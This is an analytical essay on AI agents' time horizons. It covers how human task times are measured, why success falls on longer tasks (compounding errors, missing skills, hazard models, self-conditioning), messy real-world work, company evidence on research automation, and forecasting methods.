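When length predicts success poorly, a time horizon is unstable as well as less informative. Suppose a new model has a 55% chance of success at a one-hour task, compared with 45% for the previous model, and its log-odds of success are higher by the same amount at every other length. This improvement makes the 50% horizon about 1.5 times as long if the slope b is 0.7, but 16 times as long if b is 0.1. Rapid growth in a time horizon can therefore mean either that AI is improving quickly or that length is only weakly related to success.

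Length probably measures difficulty better among METR's software tasks than among tasks from the whole economy, because the software tasks require similar skills and differ largely in how much skill they require. Tasks from the whole economy also differ in how much they depend on eyesight, specialist knowledge or dealing with people.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that horizons on real work are far shorter than benchmarks suggest, even within AI companies. According to Faisal, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also converted the same models' ECI scores into METR-style horizons, which were 33 and 41 times as long. The converted figures aren't METR measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Real work also tends to be messier than METR's tasks, so the comparison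 can't isolate the effect of length.

Kwa accepts many of these limits, agreeing that time horizons don't suit every collection of tasks. Kwa also agrees that a given horizon doesn't mean companies can hand over all shorter tasks to AI, because some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Kwa acknowledges, too, that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in a year or two. Kwa still defends the long-run rate of growth in time horizons on software and research tasks. The defence is reasonable, but it gives forecasters no way to convert a software horizon into one for nursing or management.

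### How accurate are the human times?

Even for software, a horizon can be no more accurate than the human times used to calculate it. People's times for the same task vary a lot, so the result depends on the type of average. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary mean is two and a half. Kwa estimates that using ordinary means would raise the average human time by about 25%. Using faster participants, such as engineers at leading AI companies, would lower it.

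A larger problem is that METR leaves out failed attempts when it calculates human time. Suppose one person finishes a task in two hours and two others give up after six. The recorded human time is two hours, although the task would take most people longer. Kwa explains that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, so not every failure should count as evidence that a task takes longer. But ignoring all failures probably makes human times too short.

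According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR has no usable human timings for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Timings are scarcest at the task lengths the latest models have reached, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more.

These errors affect horizons much more than doubling times. If humans took twice as long on every task as METR estimates, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the doubling time.

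*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results under different assumptions about the human times. Including the uncertainty in these times made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

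ErnestScribbler couldn't test one bias that might change the doubling time. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger participants, the human times for those tasks are too short compared with the others. METR would then be underestimating the newest models' horizons, and AI would be improving faster than the chart suggests.

Errors in experts' guesses could have the opposite effect. Kwa argues that even errors related to length wouldn't change the long-run trend much, because the tasks' human times span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. One doubling too many at the top of that range would change the rate by less than a tenth. However, Kwa also reports a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that systematic errors in the times for the longest tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. A short period contains fewer doublings, so an extra one changes the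 rate more. At one doubling every 131 days, two years contain between five and six doublings. If experts had guessed that the longest tasks take twice as long as they do, one of those doublings would be spurious, and the true doubling time would be about 160 days.

Guesses like these matter even more in the November 2026 update, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, according to Faisal. Timing people properly would be slow and expensive. If four people each spent a 40-hour week on one task, METR would have to pay for 160 hours of skilled work, and it would learn nothing about the task's length from anyone who failed.

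## Why success falls as tasks get longer

Timing people on month-long tasks is expensive, so forecasters will probably keep extrapolating from shorter ones. How far they can safely extrapolate depends on why success falls as tasks get longer.

One explanation is compounding errors. Every step carries a small risk of a mistake that ruins the task, so more steps mean more risk, even if every step is easy. The other is missing skills, because a longer task is more likely to contain a step that the system can't do at all. An agent organising a conference might fail because it mistypes one address among a thousand emails, or because it can't read the venue's floor plan.

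### Two explanations, one curve

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p independently of the others, and a single mistake is fatal. The chance of completing the task is pⁿ. If p is 99%, that is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000 steps. Success falls to 50% when the number of steps is

ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If a system has probability p of getting each step right, independently of the other steps, it has about a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps when p is 99%, 138 steps when p is 99.5%, and 693 steps when p is 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. A rise from 99% to 99.5% would barely show on most benchmarks, but it doubles the length of task that a system can complete half the time.

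Missing skills can produce the same success rates. *a slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing*, a blog post about METR's chart, treats a task as a set of subtasks drawn at random from a large pool. If the system can't yet do 1% of the subtasks in the pool, the chance that a task with 100 subtasks includes none of them is again 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

We therefore can't tell the two explanations apart from average success at each task length, but we can by repeating the same tasks. If compounding errors are the only cause of failure, the system completes each 100-step task on about 37% of its attempts. If missing skills are the only cause, it completes about 37% of the tasks every time and always fails the others.

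### The constant-hazard model

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding idea to METR's results. He used a model from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment, for an attempt that hasn't failed yet. Ord assumed that an agent's hazard is the same for every minute a person would need, which gives

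success = 2^(−t/T)

where t is the task's human time and T is the agent's 50% horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

If T is the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is T × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32 T, and the 99% horizon is about T/70. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, this gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error. Ord compared the curves by eye for six agents and judged that his fitted about as well overall as METR's logistic curve, although his has one adjustable number instead of two.

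The formula fitted people's results badly. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so the formula predicts a success rate of 0.4% at 12 hours (eight half-lives), but their actual rate was above 20%. (Ord's article gives the prediction as 6.25%, which seems to be an error.) Perhaps people are better at repairing mistakes, or perhaps the average is misleading because it combines strong and weak participants.

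In February 2026, Ord abandoned the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a new analysis based on the Weibull distribution, which adds a second number, k:

success = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply for a solver with a 50% horizon of one hour.

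| k | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 10-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 0.1% |
| 0.6 (typical AI model) | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 6% |
| 0.37 (people) | 3 minutes | 0.04 seconds | 20% |

No task takes a person 0.04 seconds, so these curves are unreliable far from the data. METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

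The average hazard can fall as attempts go on even if no task gets safer, so a falling hazard isn't necessarily good news for long tasks. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half carry a 10% risk. The average risk on the first step is 5.5%. By step 51, nearly all the surviving attempts are at the safer tasks, so the average risk is about 1.1%. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first article.

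*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that in a standard model where some tasks are riskier than others, a curve with a k of 0.6 could come from tasks whose own k is 0.6 or any higher number. The hazard within each task could therefore be falling, constant or rising, and measuring the same curve more precisely wouldn't reveal which.

### Testing execution alone

Sinha and colleagues avoided the problem by designing a task that required no skill the model lacked. The prompt contained a list of common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The list contained all the knowledge the model needed, and the word given on each turn determined the next step, so the model only had to carry out the plan.

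Seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to answer over many turns without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, a model's chance would not fall to about 50% until turn 69. The models did worse than a constant error rate would predict because their accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

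Two likely causes were the growing amount of text in the prompt and the models' own earlier mistakes. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. They scored only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so inheriting a wrong total didn't count as a new mistake.

When all the earlier answers were right, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect on turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong earlier answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest it happens because language models learn to continue the text they are given, including its pattern of mistakes. Larger models handled long prompts better but were no less affected by their own errors.

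Training a model to reason removed the effect, but prompting it to write a chain of thought didn't. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations, or because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts afresh each time. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that don't reason, but asking them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

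Reasoning also let models do far more steps in one reply. Even the largest models tested couldn't reliably add more than six numbers without it. GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If the risk of a mistake was the same at every step, GPT-5 made about one mistake per 10,000 steps. Newer models have since replaced both.

The experiment shows that errors can accumulate even when a model has every skill it needs. The task is artificial, and a short program would do it perfectly, but Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, including one on shopping websites.

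Zhao also found that the same steps can be harder inside a longer task. Each step of Zhao's task multiplied the previous result by one listed number and added another. The model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 such chains in a 24-step version and a 48-step version, eight times each, and both versions had the same first 24 steps. It got all of those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

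Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did even worse when Zhao doubled the length from 48 steps to 96. Its success rate on the steps that both versions shared was 31.5 percentage points lower in the long version. When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct value, its error rate returned to that of a short task.

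The formula pⁿ therefore overestimates success on long tasks if p comes from short ones, because p can fall as n grows. Both models were small, and neither Zhao's task nor Sinha and colleagues' resembled an agent's normal work.

### Running the same task again

METR runs its agents on each task several times, so its data can help separate compounding errors from missing skills. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every run of every task, six runs would all succeed or all fail on only one task in 32.

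Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, all of a system's runs on a task had the same result. They calculated that this would have happened in only about 60% of cases if the runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the system and the task's length. Even 60% is high because many tasks are far shorter or far longer than a system's horizon, so most runs on them should have the same result.

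The extra agreement shows that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty for AI. Missing skills would produce this pattern, since a system that can't do a necessary step will fail the task every time.

However, compounding errors can also produce unanimous results if steps are riskier in some tasks than in others. Suppose two tasks each have 200 steps, none of them impossible. If each step in the first task succeeds 99.99% of the time, the whole task succeeds 98% of the time, and there is an 89% chance that six runs all succeed. If each step in the second succeeds 97% of the time, the whole task succeeds 0.2% of the time, and six runs will almost certainly all fail. In the mixed third of GPT-5's results, the agent completed each task on some runs and failed it on others, which is direct evidence of chance failures.

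Runs might also agree because they share a cause, such as a faulty server. Zhao compared METR runs launched at about the same time with runs launched separately and found no clear sign of a shared cause. However, the test would probably have missed a modest effect.

Zhao also used pairs of runs to study how risk changes within a task. If the hazard is constant and the same for both tasks, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task, so the chance that an agent succeeds in both one-hour runs should equal its success rate on the two-hour task. If the chance is higher, the second hour of the two-hour task must be riskier than the first.

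This method indicated a rising hazard for all five of the leading models in METR's original data, and for three of the five leading models that had suitable pairs of runs in the larger data set. None of Zhao's main analyses found clear evidence of a falling hazard, so Ord's later conclusion may well result from mixing easy and hard tasks.

The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker. It disappears in the larger data set when Zhao uses only tasks that METR timed people doing. The method also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task, which wasn't true of the arithmetic chains. If longer tasks are harder from the start, the results would look the same as if the hazard rose. To distinguish the two explanations, testers would have to give short and long tasks the same opening steps and record whether each run is still correct at fixed points.

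### Noticing and repairing mistakes

The formula pⁿ assumes that every mistake is fatal, but people and agents often repair their mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on a share e of its steps, and notices and repairs a share r of those mistakes, its chance of success is

(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

Only the unrepaired mistakes count. Suppose the agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps.

| Mistakes repaired | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success is 50% |
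|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 69 |
| 90% | 90% | 693 |
| 99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Better repair can therefore lengthen an agent's horizon a hundredfold, even if the agent makes mistakes just as often. Repairs take extra steps, but few repairs are needed at this error rate. If each takes five steps, the agent needs only about five more steps per hundred.

The table overstates the agent's chance of success if the agent can't undo a mistake, such as an email sent to the wrong person, or if one misunderstanding causes both the mistake and the failure to notice it. For example, an agent that has misread its instructions may check its work carefully against the wrong goal.

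Another way to correct errors is the voting that Meyerson and colleagues used for the million-move Tower of Hanoi. Suppose an answer needs a lead of k votes to win. (This k has nothing to do with the Weibull one.) In the simplest case, with one right answer and one wrong one, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 99%, a lead of three votes leaves about one wrong decision in a million, which would give a 36% chance of completing a million-step task. A lead of four votes raises that chance to about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks can be made reliable with surprisingly few extra votes per step.

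Voting can correct occasional slips, but it lowers accuracy when the system lacks a skill and is usually wrong. If p is 40%, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of choosing the right answer to 23%. Voting also depends on the errors being independent. Meyerson and colleagues tested one model twice on 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times, but one step in the full run still needed 18 rounds of voting.

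### What each explanation implies for very long tasks

The remedy depends on whether a system fails at long tasks because of independent slips or missing skills. Suppose it succeeds in 37% of its attempts, and someone can recognise a correct result. If its failures are independent slips, five attempts at a task give it a 90% chance of at least one success. If it lacks the skills for the other 63% of tasks, it will still complete only 37% however often it tries, and it needs better training or help with the steps it can't do.

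The risk of failure from compounding errors also depends on the total number of steps, while the risk from missing skills depends on something closer to Wood's count of distinct acts, because a system that can do one kind of step can usually do it again. In a task with 10,000 steps of 50 different kinds, a system that lacks a random 1% of skills has a 61% chance of having all 50 that it needs. A system with a 1% risk of an unrepaired error on every step has practically no chance of finishing.

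*a slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing* makes a similar point about repetition, and adds that longer tasks may offer more ways around an obstacle but may also require harder planning. The author is unsure about the mechanism, but the author's best guess is that the share of subtasks AI systems cannot do shrinks as developers collect more relevant training data. If so, horizons would grow more slowly if the supply of data grew more slowly, and progress in software might not carry over to medicine or robotics.

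For tasks near a system's current horizon, runs of the same task tend to agree, so differences between tasks matter more than the risk of failure at each step. But as tasks get longer, even a very small risk per step becomes decisive. To have an even chance of finishing a project of 100,000 steps, a system with every necessary skill would still need to average no more than one unrepaired fatal mistake in about 144,000 steps.

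## Messy tasks with unclear goals and slow feedback

An agent can fix a mistake only if it finds out about it. On a software task, it can run its code and often see within seconds that something is wrong. A manager who changes a hospital's shift pattern may wait months for evidence, and the nurses and the finance department may disagree about what counts as success. Work like this is messy, which loosely means that it has features of real work that clean tests remove. Messiness has at least five parts.

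| Part | Example | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear success criteria | A client wants a logo that "feels more modern" | Verifiability |
| Missing context | Nobody wrote down why the billing code skips Sundays | What the solver knows |
| Interaction with people | A negotiator's next offer depends on the other side's reply | Structural complexity |
| Irreversible actions | An agent emails a wrong price list to every customer | The chance of repairing a mistake |
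| Slow feedback | A school changes how it teaches reading | Verifiability |

Only interaction with people clearly adds structural complexity. Each person adds dependencies, and their replies can change the remaining steps, which Wood called dynamic complexity. Missing context makes work on the billing code more difficult but not more complex, because the code has the same parts whether or not someone knows the reason for the Sunday rule.

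Irreversible actions also make a task harder without adding steps. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps and repairs 90% of its mistakes. It then has a 90% chance of completing a 100-step task. If half of those repairs become impossible, its chance falls to 58%.

Slow feedback limits how much a solver can learn by trying. An agent that tests 100 ideas one after another needs less than two hours if each result takes a minute, but 25 years if each takes three months.

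### METR's messiness ratings

In the 2025 paper that introduced time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues gave each of METR's longer tasks one point for every messy feature it had from a list of 16, such as limited resources, real-time coordination and mistakes that can't be undone. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

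Agents did worse on the messier tasks than the tasks' length predicted. Each extra point of messiness went with a drop of about 8 percentage points in the success rate. The result doesn't show which of the 16 features cause trouble, because it is a correlation and the score counts them all equally. It also can't be extended to the research paper, because twelve extra points would lower the success rate by 96 percentage points, which is impossible for an agent that starts at 50%.

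Success rates were lower on the messier half of the tasks, but they rose about as fast as on the cleaner half. This is some evidence that messiness delays AI progress but doesn't stop it, although even the messier half was much cleaner than most jobs.

In the same paper, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to solve a small set of real problems in METR's own code. A task that takes a staff member an hour can therefore take a full day for a skilled newcomer who lacks context on the code.

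### Passing the tests and being usable

Automatic scoring can hide a lack of clear success criteria, because the tests check only what someone thought to write down. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source software projects, and its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. None of that code was ready to use, because it lacked tests or documentation or didn't meet the project's quality standards.

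The score was therefore 38% or zero, depending on who marked the work. But zero understates the code's value, because bringing a passing attempt up to standard would have taken 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time an experienced developer needed for the whole task.

Kwa's January 2026 note for METR gives a reason to expect such gaps to persist. Anything a program can grade can also serve as a training exercise, and developers train models heavily on such exercises. A benchmark designer who wants automatic scores that don't overstate real performance must therefore build more realistic exercises than the AI companies do, which is hard.

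### Tasks that need judgement

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported on tasks that no program could grade. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

A result of zero deserves more weight when the model has made more attempts. If a quarter of a model's designs were useful, ten attempts would still produce no useful design about 6% of the time, but a hundred attempts would almost certainly produce at least one.

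The models had nonetheless improved. METR rated the best designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can clear the bar and still not be worth running. Two ratings a year apart are also little evidence of how fast the models are improving, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

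An earlier test found a similar contrast within one model. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. It also occasionally misread subtle instructions on the software tasks. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

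Models can fail at messy tasks because they don't work out what to aim for. Clean benchmarks don't test this, because they specify the goal in advance. A model that can optimise any measure it is given may still choose the wrong measure.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, such as product design, animation and data analysis. The median project took the professional about 11 hours. People judge whether the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's, so an agent can't succeed just by passing a set of tests.

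Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that AI improves only where a program can check the answer. But the index leaves out much of what makes freelancing messy. The agent receives a written brief and all the necessary files, and the index excludes projects that require talking to the client, such as design work where the designer learns the client's preferences over several meetings.

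### Work inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at requests from OpenAI's own researchers. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes needed at least one human intervention.

The analysis left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. This probably overstates the agents' performance, because messy work is the most likely to end without a clear result.

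OpenAI published new figures in November using an updated method that counts only tasks agents completed without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates in the first two rows below. The last two rows apply METR's straight-line formula to those rates, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
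|---|---|---|
| **Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks** | 23% | 46% |
| **Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks** | 13% | 35% |
| **Implied 50% horizon** | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| **Implied 80% horizon** | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

October's 80% horizon matches Naam's estimate for OpenAI. Naam compared his estimate with a horizon based on the same models' benchmark scores, which was 33 times as long, and concludes that benchmarks badly mislead people about real work.

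Using the 80% horizon makes the gap look especially wide. If the working week that Faisal cited for GPT-6 Astra is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, it is about 18 times the 50% horizon in the table. The 80% horizon is also sensitive to small changes in the data, because 80% is far from the two measured success rates. If the success rate on the longer tasks in October had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have risen to 24 minutes, because the line would have been steeper. The 50% horizon would have changed by only about five minutes.

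Some of the remaining gap may arise because the time estimates refer to different people. METR times newcomers, while a company may estimate how long its own researchers would need. If those researchers are 5 to 18 times as fast as newcomers, as METR's own staff were, correcting for this alone would shrink a 33-fold gap to about twofold to sevenfold. Context would then explain much of the gap, but partly by making people faster, not only because agents do worse without it.

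Impossible requests, which Naam lists among the objections he has received, could also matter. Suppose 15% of the tasks were impossible to complete as requested, perhaps because the data didn't exist. An agent would then need to succeed on 94% of the other tasks to reach 80% overall. If its log-odds of success fall by 0.7 with each doubling of task length, its measured 80% horizon would be a quarter of what it would be without the impossible tasks. Its 50% horizon would shrink by less than a third.

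Naam's comparison therefore supports a narrower conclusion than his title, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. A benchmark horizon of a week does not justify expecting an AI system to finish a week of real work. But the size of the gap between benchmark and real-work performance depends heavily on the chosen success rate and on whose working time is used to measure task length.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing. The table supports this at an 80% success rate, where the horizon rose by only about a quarter in seven months. At 50%, the horizon doubled roughly every five months, compared with 3.6 months in METR's latest results. The agents improved about equally on both groups of tasks in percentage points, but in log-odds they gained more on the longer tasks (about 1.3, compared with 1.0), which flattens the fitted curve and limits the growth of the 80% horizon.

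Even the 50% trend may reflect more than the models' ability. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. If they stopped giving agents hopeless tasks, the success rate would rise even if the models hadn't improved.

### A project is not a bundle of tasks

The companies' figures count separate requests, which someone has already separated from a larger project. The software engineer Steve Newman argues in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* that such counts leave out much of the work. Someone who completes one part of a large project also learns a little about the rest of it, and twenty small discoveries may eventually lead them to rethink the whole design. If a separate agent does each part and then loses its memory, nobody accumulates those discoveries.

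Newman compares two of his own projects. Three people built the first version of Writely, which became Google Docs, in about four months, or one person-year of work. They could keep the whole system in their heads and fix problems as they came up. Scalyr, a system for searching huge quantities of computer logs, took about 100 person-years. Fixing faults one by one was no longer sustainable across thousands of servers, so the engineers had to spot patterns and make single changes that removed a whole category of faults. After its largest customer left, the company spent months working out what its real advantage was, then years rebuilding around it.

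Newman disputes the view that once AI can plan, break down work and correct its errors for a month, it can do so for a year by applying the same skills repeatedly. He says the habits that served him well on Writely would often have got in the way at Scalyr.

Newman describes what Wood calls coordinative and dynamic complexity, because every part depends on the others and the plan changes during the work. Here, the task's structure does make it more difficult. But Newman also describes the solver's ability to keep learning on the job, which software that preserves an agent's notes can partly supply. For example, letting a model keep its earlier reasoning nearly tripled its score on ARC-AGI-3's public games.

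Two projects from one career are weak evidence for a general rule. A commenter who researches language models objects that typical research projects last only three or four months and that even major ones are easy to split into parts. The commenter thinks AI companies' research may be easier to automate than software engineering as a whole.

When Newman wrote, leading models had a 50% horizon of about two hours. He counted about 16 doublings from there to 100 person-years, which would take until about 2035 at seven months each. Starting from a horizon of one working week in November 2026, with a doubling every 3.6 months, the same calculation gives 2030. Newman warned against taking such estimates too seriously. They assume that every doubling is equally easy, but later doublings may take longer if larger projects keep requiring new skills.

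### Testing "hard but not complex"

Nobody seems to have compared AI's performance on pairs of tasks that differ only in their dependencies, which would test the slogan that AI can do hard tasks but not complex ones. The available evidence still counts against the slogan if "complex" means having many interdependent parts. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had 17 million lines, and a single broken dependency could have ruined it. AI could handle that many dependencies because a computer checked each step.

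The slogan fits the evidence better if "complex" means messy. METR's agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, and Mythos 5 solved very difficult software problems but chose the wrong measures of success on an open-ended one. With that meaning, a clearer version of the slogan would be that AI is worse at tasks whose goals, context or feedback are poor.

Even this version doesn't fit every result. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for running and serving models. Someone ranking the two jobs by how messy they sound would probably have expected the opposite, because monitoring sounds more open-ended and code is easier to test. The coding tasks may have been longer, or had stricter speed requirements that only specialists know how to meet.

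OpenAI's agents also do well at some work that depends on a great deal of context. In the September report, colleagues said the agents were excellent at troubleshooting the company's internal research systems. Several teams that had held help sessions for researchers saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them to focus on other improvements. An agent can read the logs, try a repair and see at once whether it worked, and this quick feedback may make up for a lot of missing context.

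### A lag or a lasting barrier?

AI systems have become more successful at messy work as benchmark scores have risen. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, and OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months. So far, messiness looks much more like a lag than a fixed barrier, although nobody knows whether the lag is growing.

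The evidence is weakest for choosing what to work on. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote. Researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

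Anthropic uses a looser measure, which counts a task as led by Claude if Claude completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI, the share of the company's AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude supplied some of the ratings. A human supervisor can also provide the judgement that the model lacks.

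Outsiders cannot easily check how far such gains extend to tasks with unclear goals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to The Rundown AI, the main public figure is that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (1.5 to 2.8). Progress on tasks with unclear goals could be faster or slower, and this figure does not measure it.

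Progress will probably be faster on some of the five parts of messiness than on others. Companies can supply missing context by giving agents access to old messages, meeting notes and code. They can clarify success criteria by paying experts to grade samples of work, and make many actions reversible by having agents work on a copy first. Each change makes the task easier without requiring a better model.

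Slow feedback is different because often neither a company nor a cleverer model can speed it up. AI might predict the result of a five-year study of a reading programme from earlier studies, but it would still have to wait five years to find out whether the prediction was right. People have to wait too, and each person completes only a few such projects in a career. An AI system that could learn from the records of thousands of projects might therefore outperform people, even though it would still learn slowly from its own decisions.

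## Forecasting from trends and from the nature of tasks

Forecasters have years of measurements of AI's success at shorter software tasks and can extend the trend. No such measurements exist for projects that take years, so forecasts about them have to come from reasoning about what the work demands. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Ege Erdil (2025) thinks that extrapolation is often better for predicting progress on tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, but that reasoning about tasks is much better for those it can't do at all. He expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it can't yet do, so he thinks forecasters who only extrapolate will badly underestimate that value.

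### Failed extrapolations

Erdil's oldest example is a 2012 estimate by the economist Robin Hanson, who asked AI experts how much of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered in 20 years. At the pace they reported, human-level AI would take another century or more.

In 2013, an influential economics paper by Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over. They assumed a computer can do only tasks for which a programmer can write rules covering every contingency. Deep learning, in which a network learns from examples, soon made that assumption false. During the 2010s, most successful systems learned from labelled examples to predict a label, such as whether a photo contains a cat. Economists began to call AI systems "prediction machines" and expected them mainly to make predictions cheaper. Systems that write essays and programs followed within a few years.

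Frey and Osborne reasoned about what tasks demand, which is the method Erdil recommends, so "extrapolation" doesn't describe their work well. But they took those demands from the technique of their day, so reasoning about tasks can fail in the same way as extending a trend. The part of their argument that has lasted is that computers would do best where people can measure success. Erdil agrees that measurability matters, though now because it makes reinforcement learning easier.

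Erdil's warning about linear extrapolation has held up better. In March 2025 he wrote that AI would do very badly on any good benchmark of remote work, and that a linear extrapolation might put success decades or centuries away. The Remote Labor Index appeared that October, with a best score of 2.5%. If the score had been zero two years earlier, a straight line would have reached 41% in about 2056, but Claude Fable 5.2 reached it thirteen months after the index appeared.

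### The brain's computing budget

For tasks that people can do and AI can't, Erdil starts from the human brain, which shows that a solution exists and roughly what it costs. His unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. He lists four things that would together be enough to build a network that can do any mental task a person can:

- A computer that performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the brain's speed.
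- About 10²⁴ FLOP for training, since a person lives for about a billion (10⁹) seconds by the age of 30.
- As much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime.
- A good enough learning algorithm. It should take up less than 100 megabytes, because the genome has to contain the brain's, and take less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP to find, because physics limits how much useful computation evolution could have done.

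Leading AI systems passed 10²⁴ FLOP of training in about 2023, and Erdil considers the data sufficient for most tasks. Only the algorithm is missing. He assumes that the total computation needed to find it is equally likely to fall within any factor of ten between what people have already spent, at most about 10³⁰ FLOP, and 10⁴⁵. If the total spent grows a thousandfold by 2030, the search covers three of the 15 remaining factors of ten:

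chance of finding the algorithm = 3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

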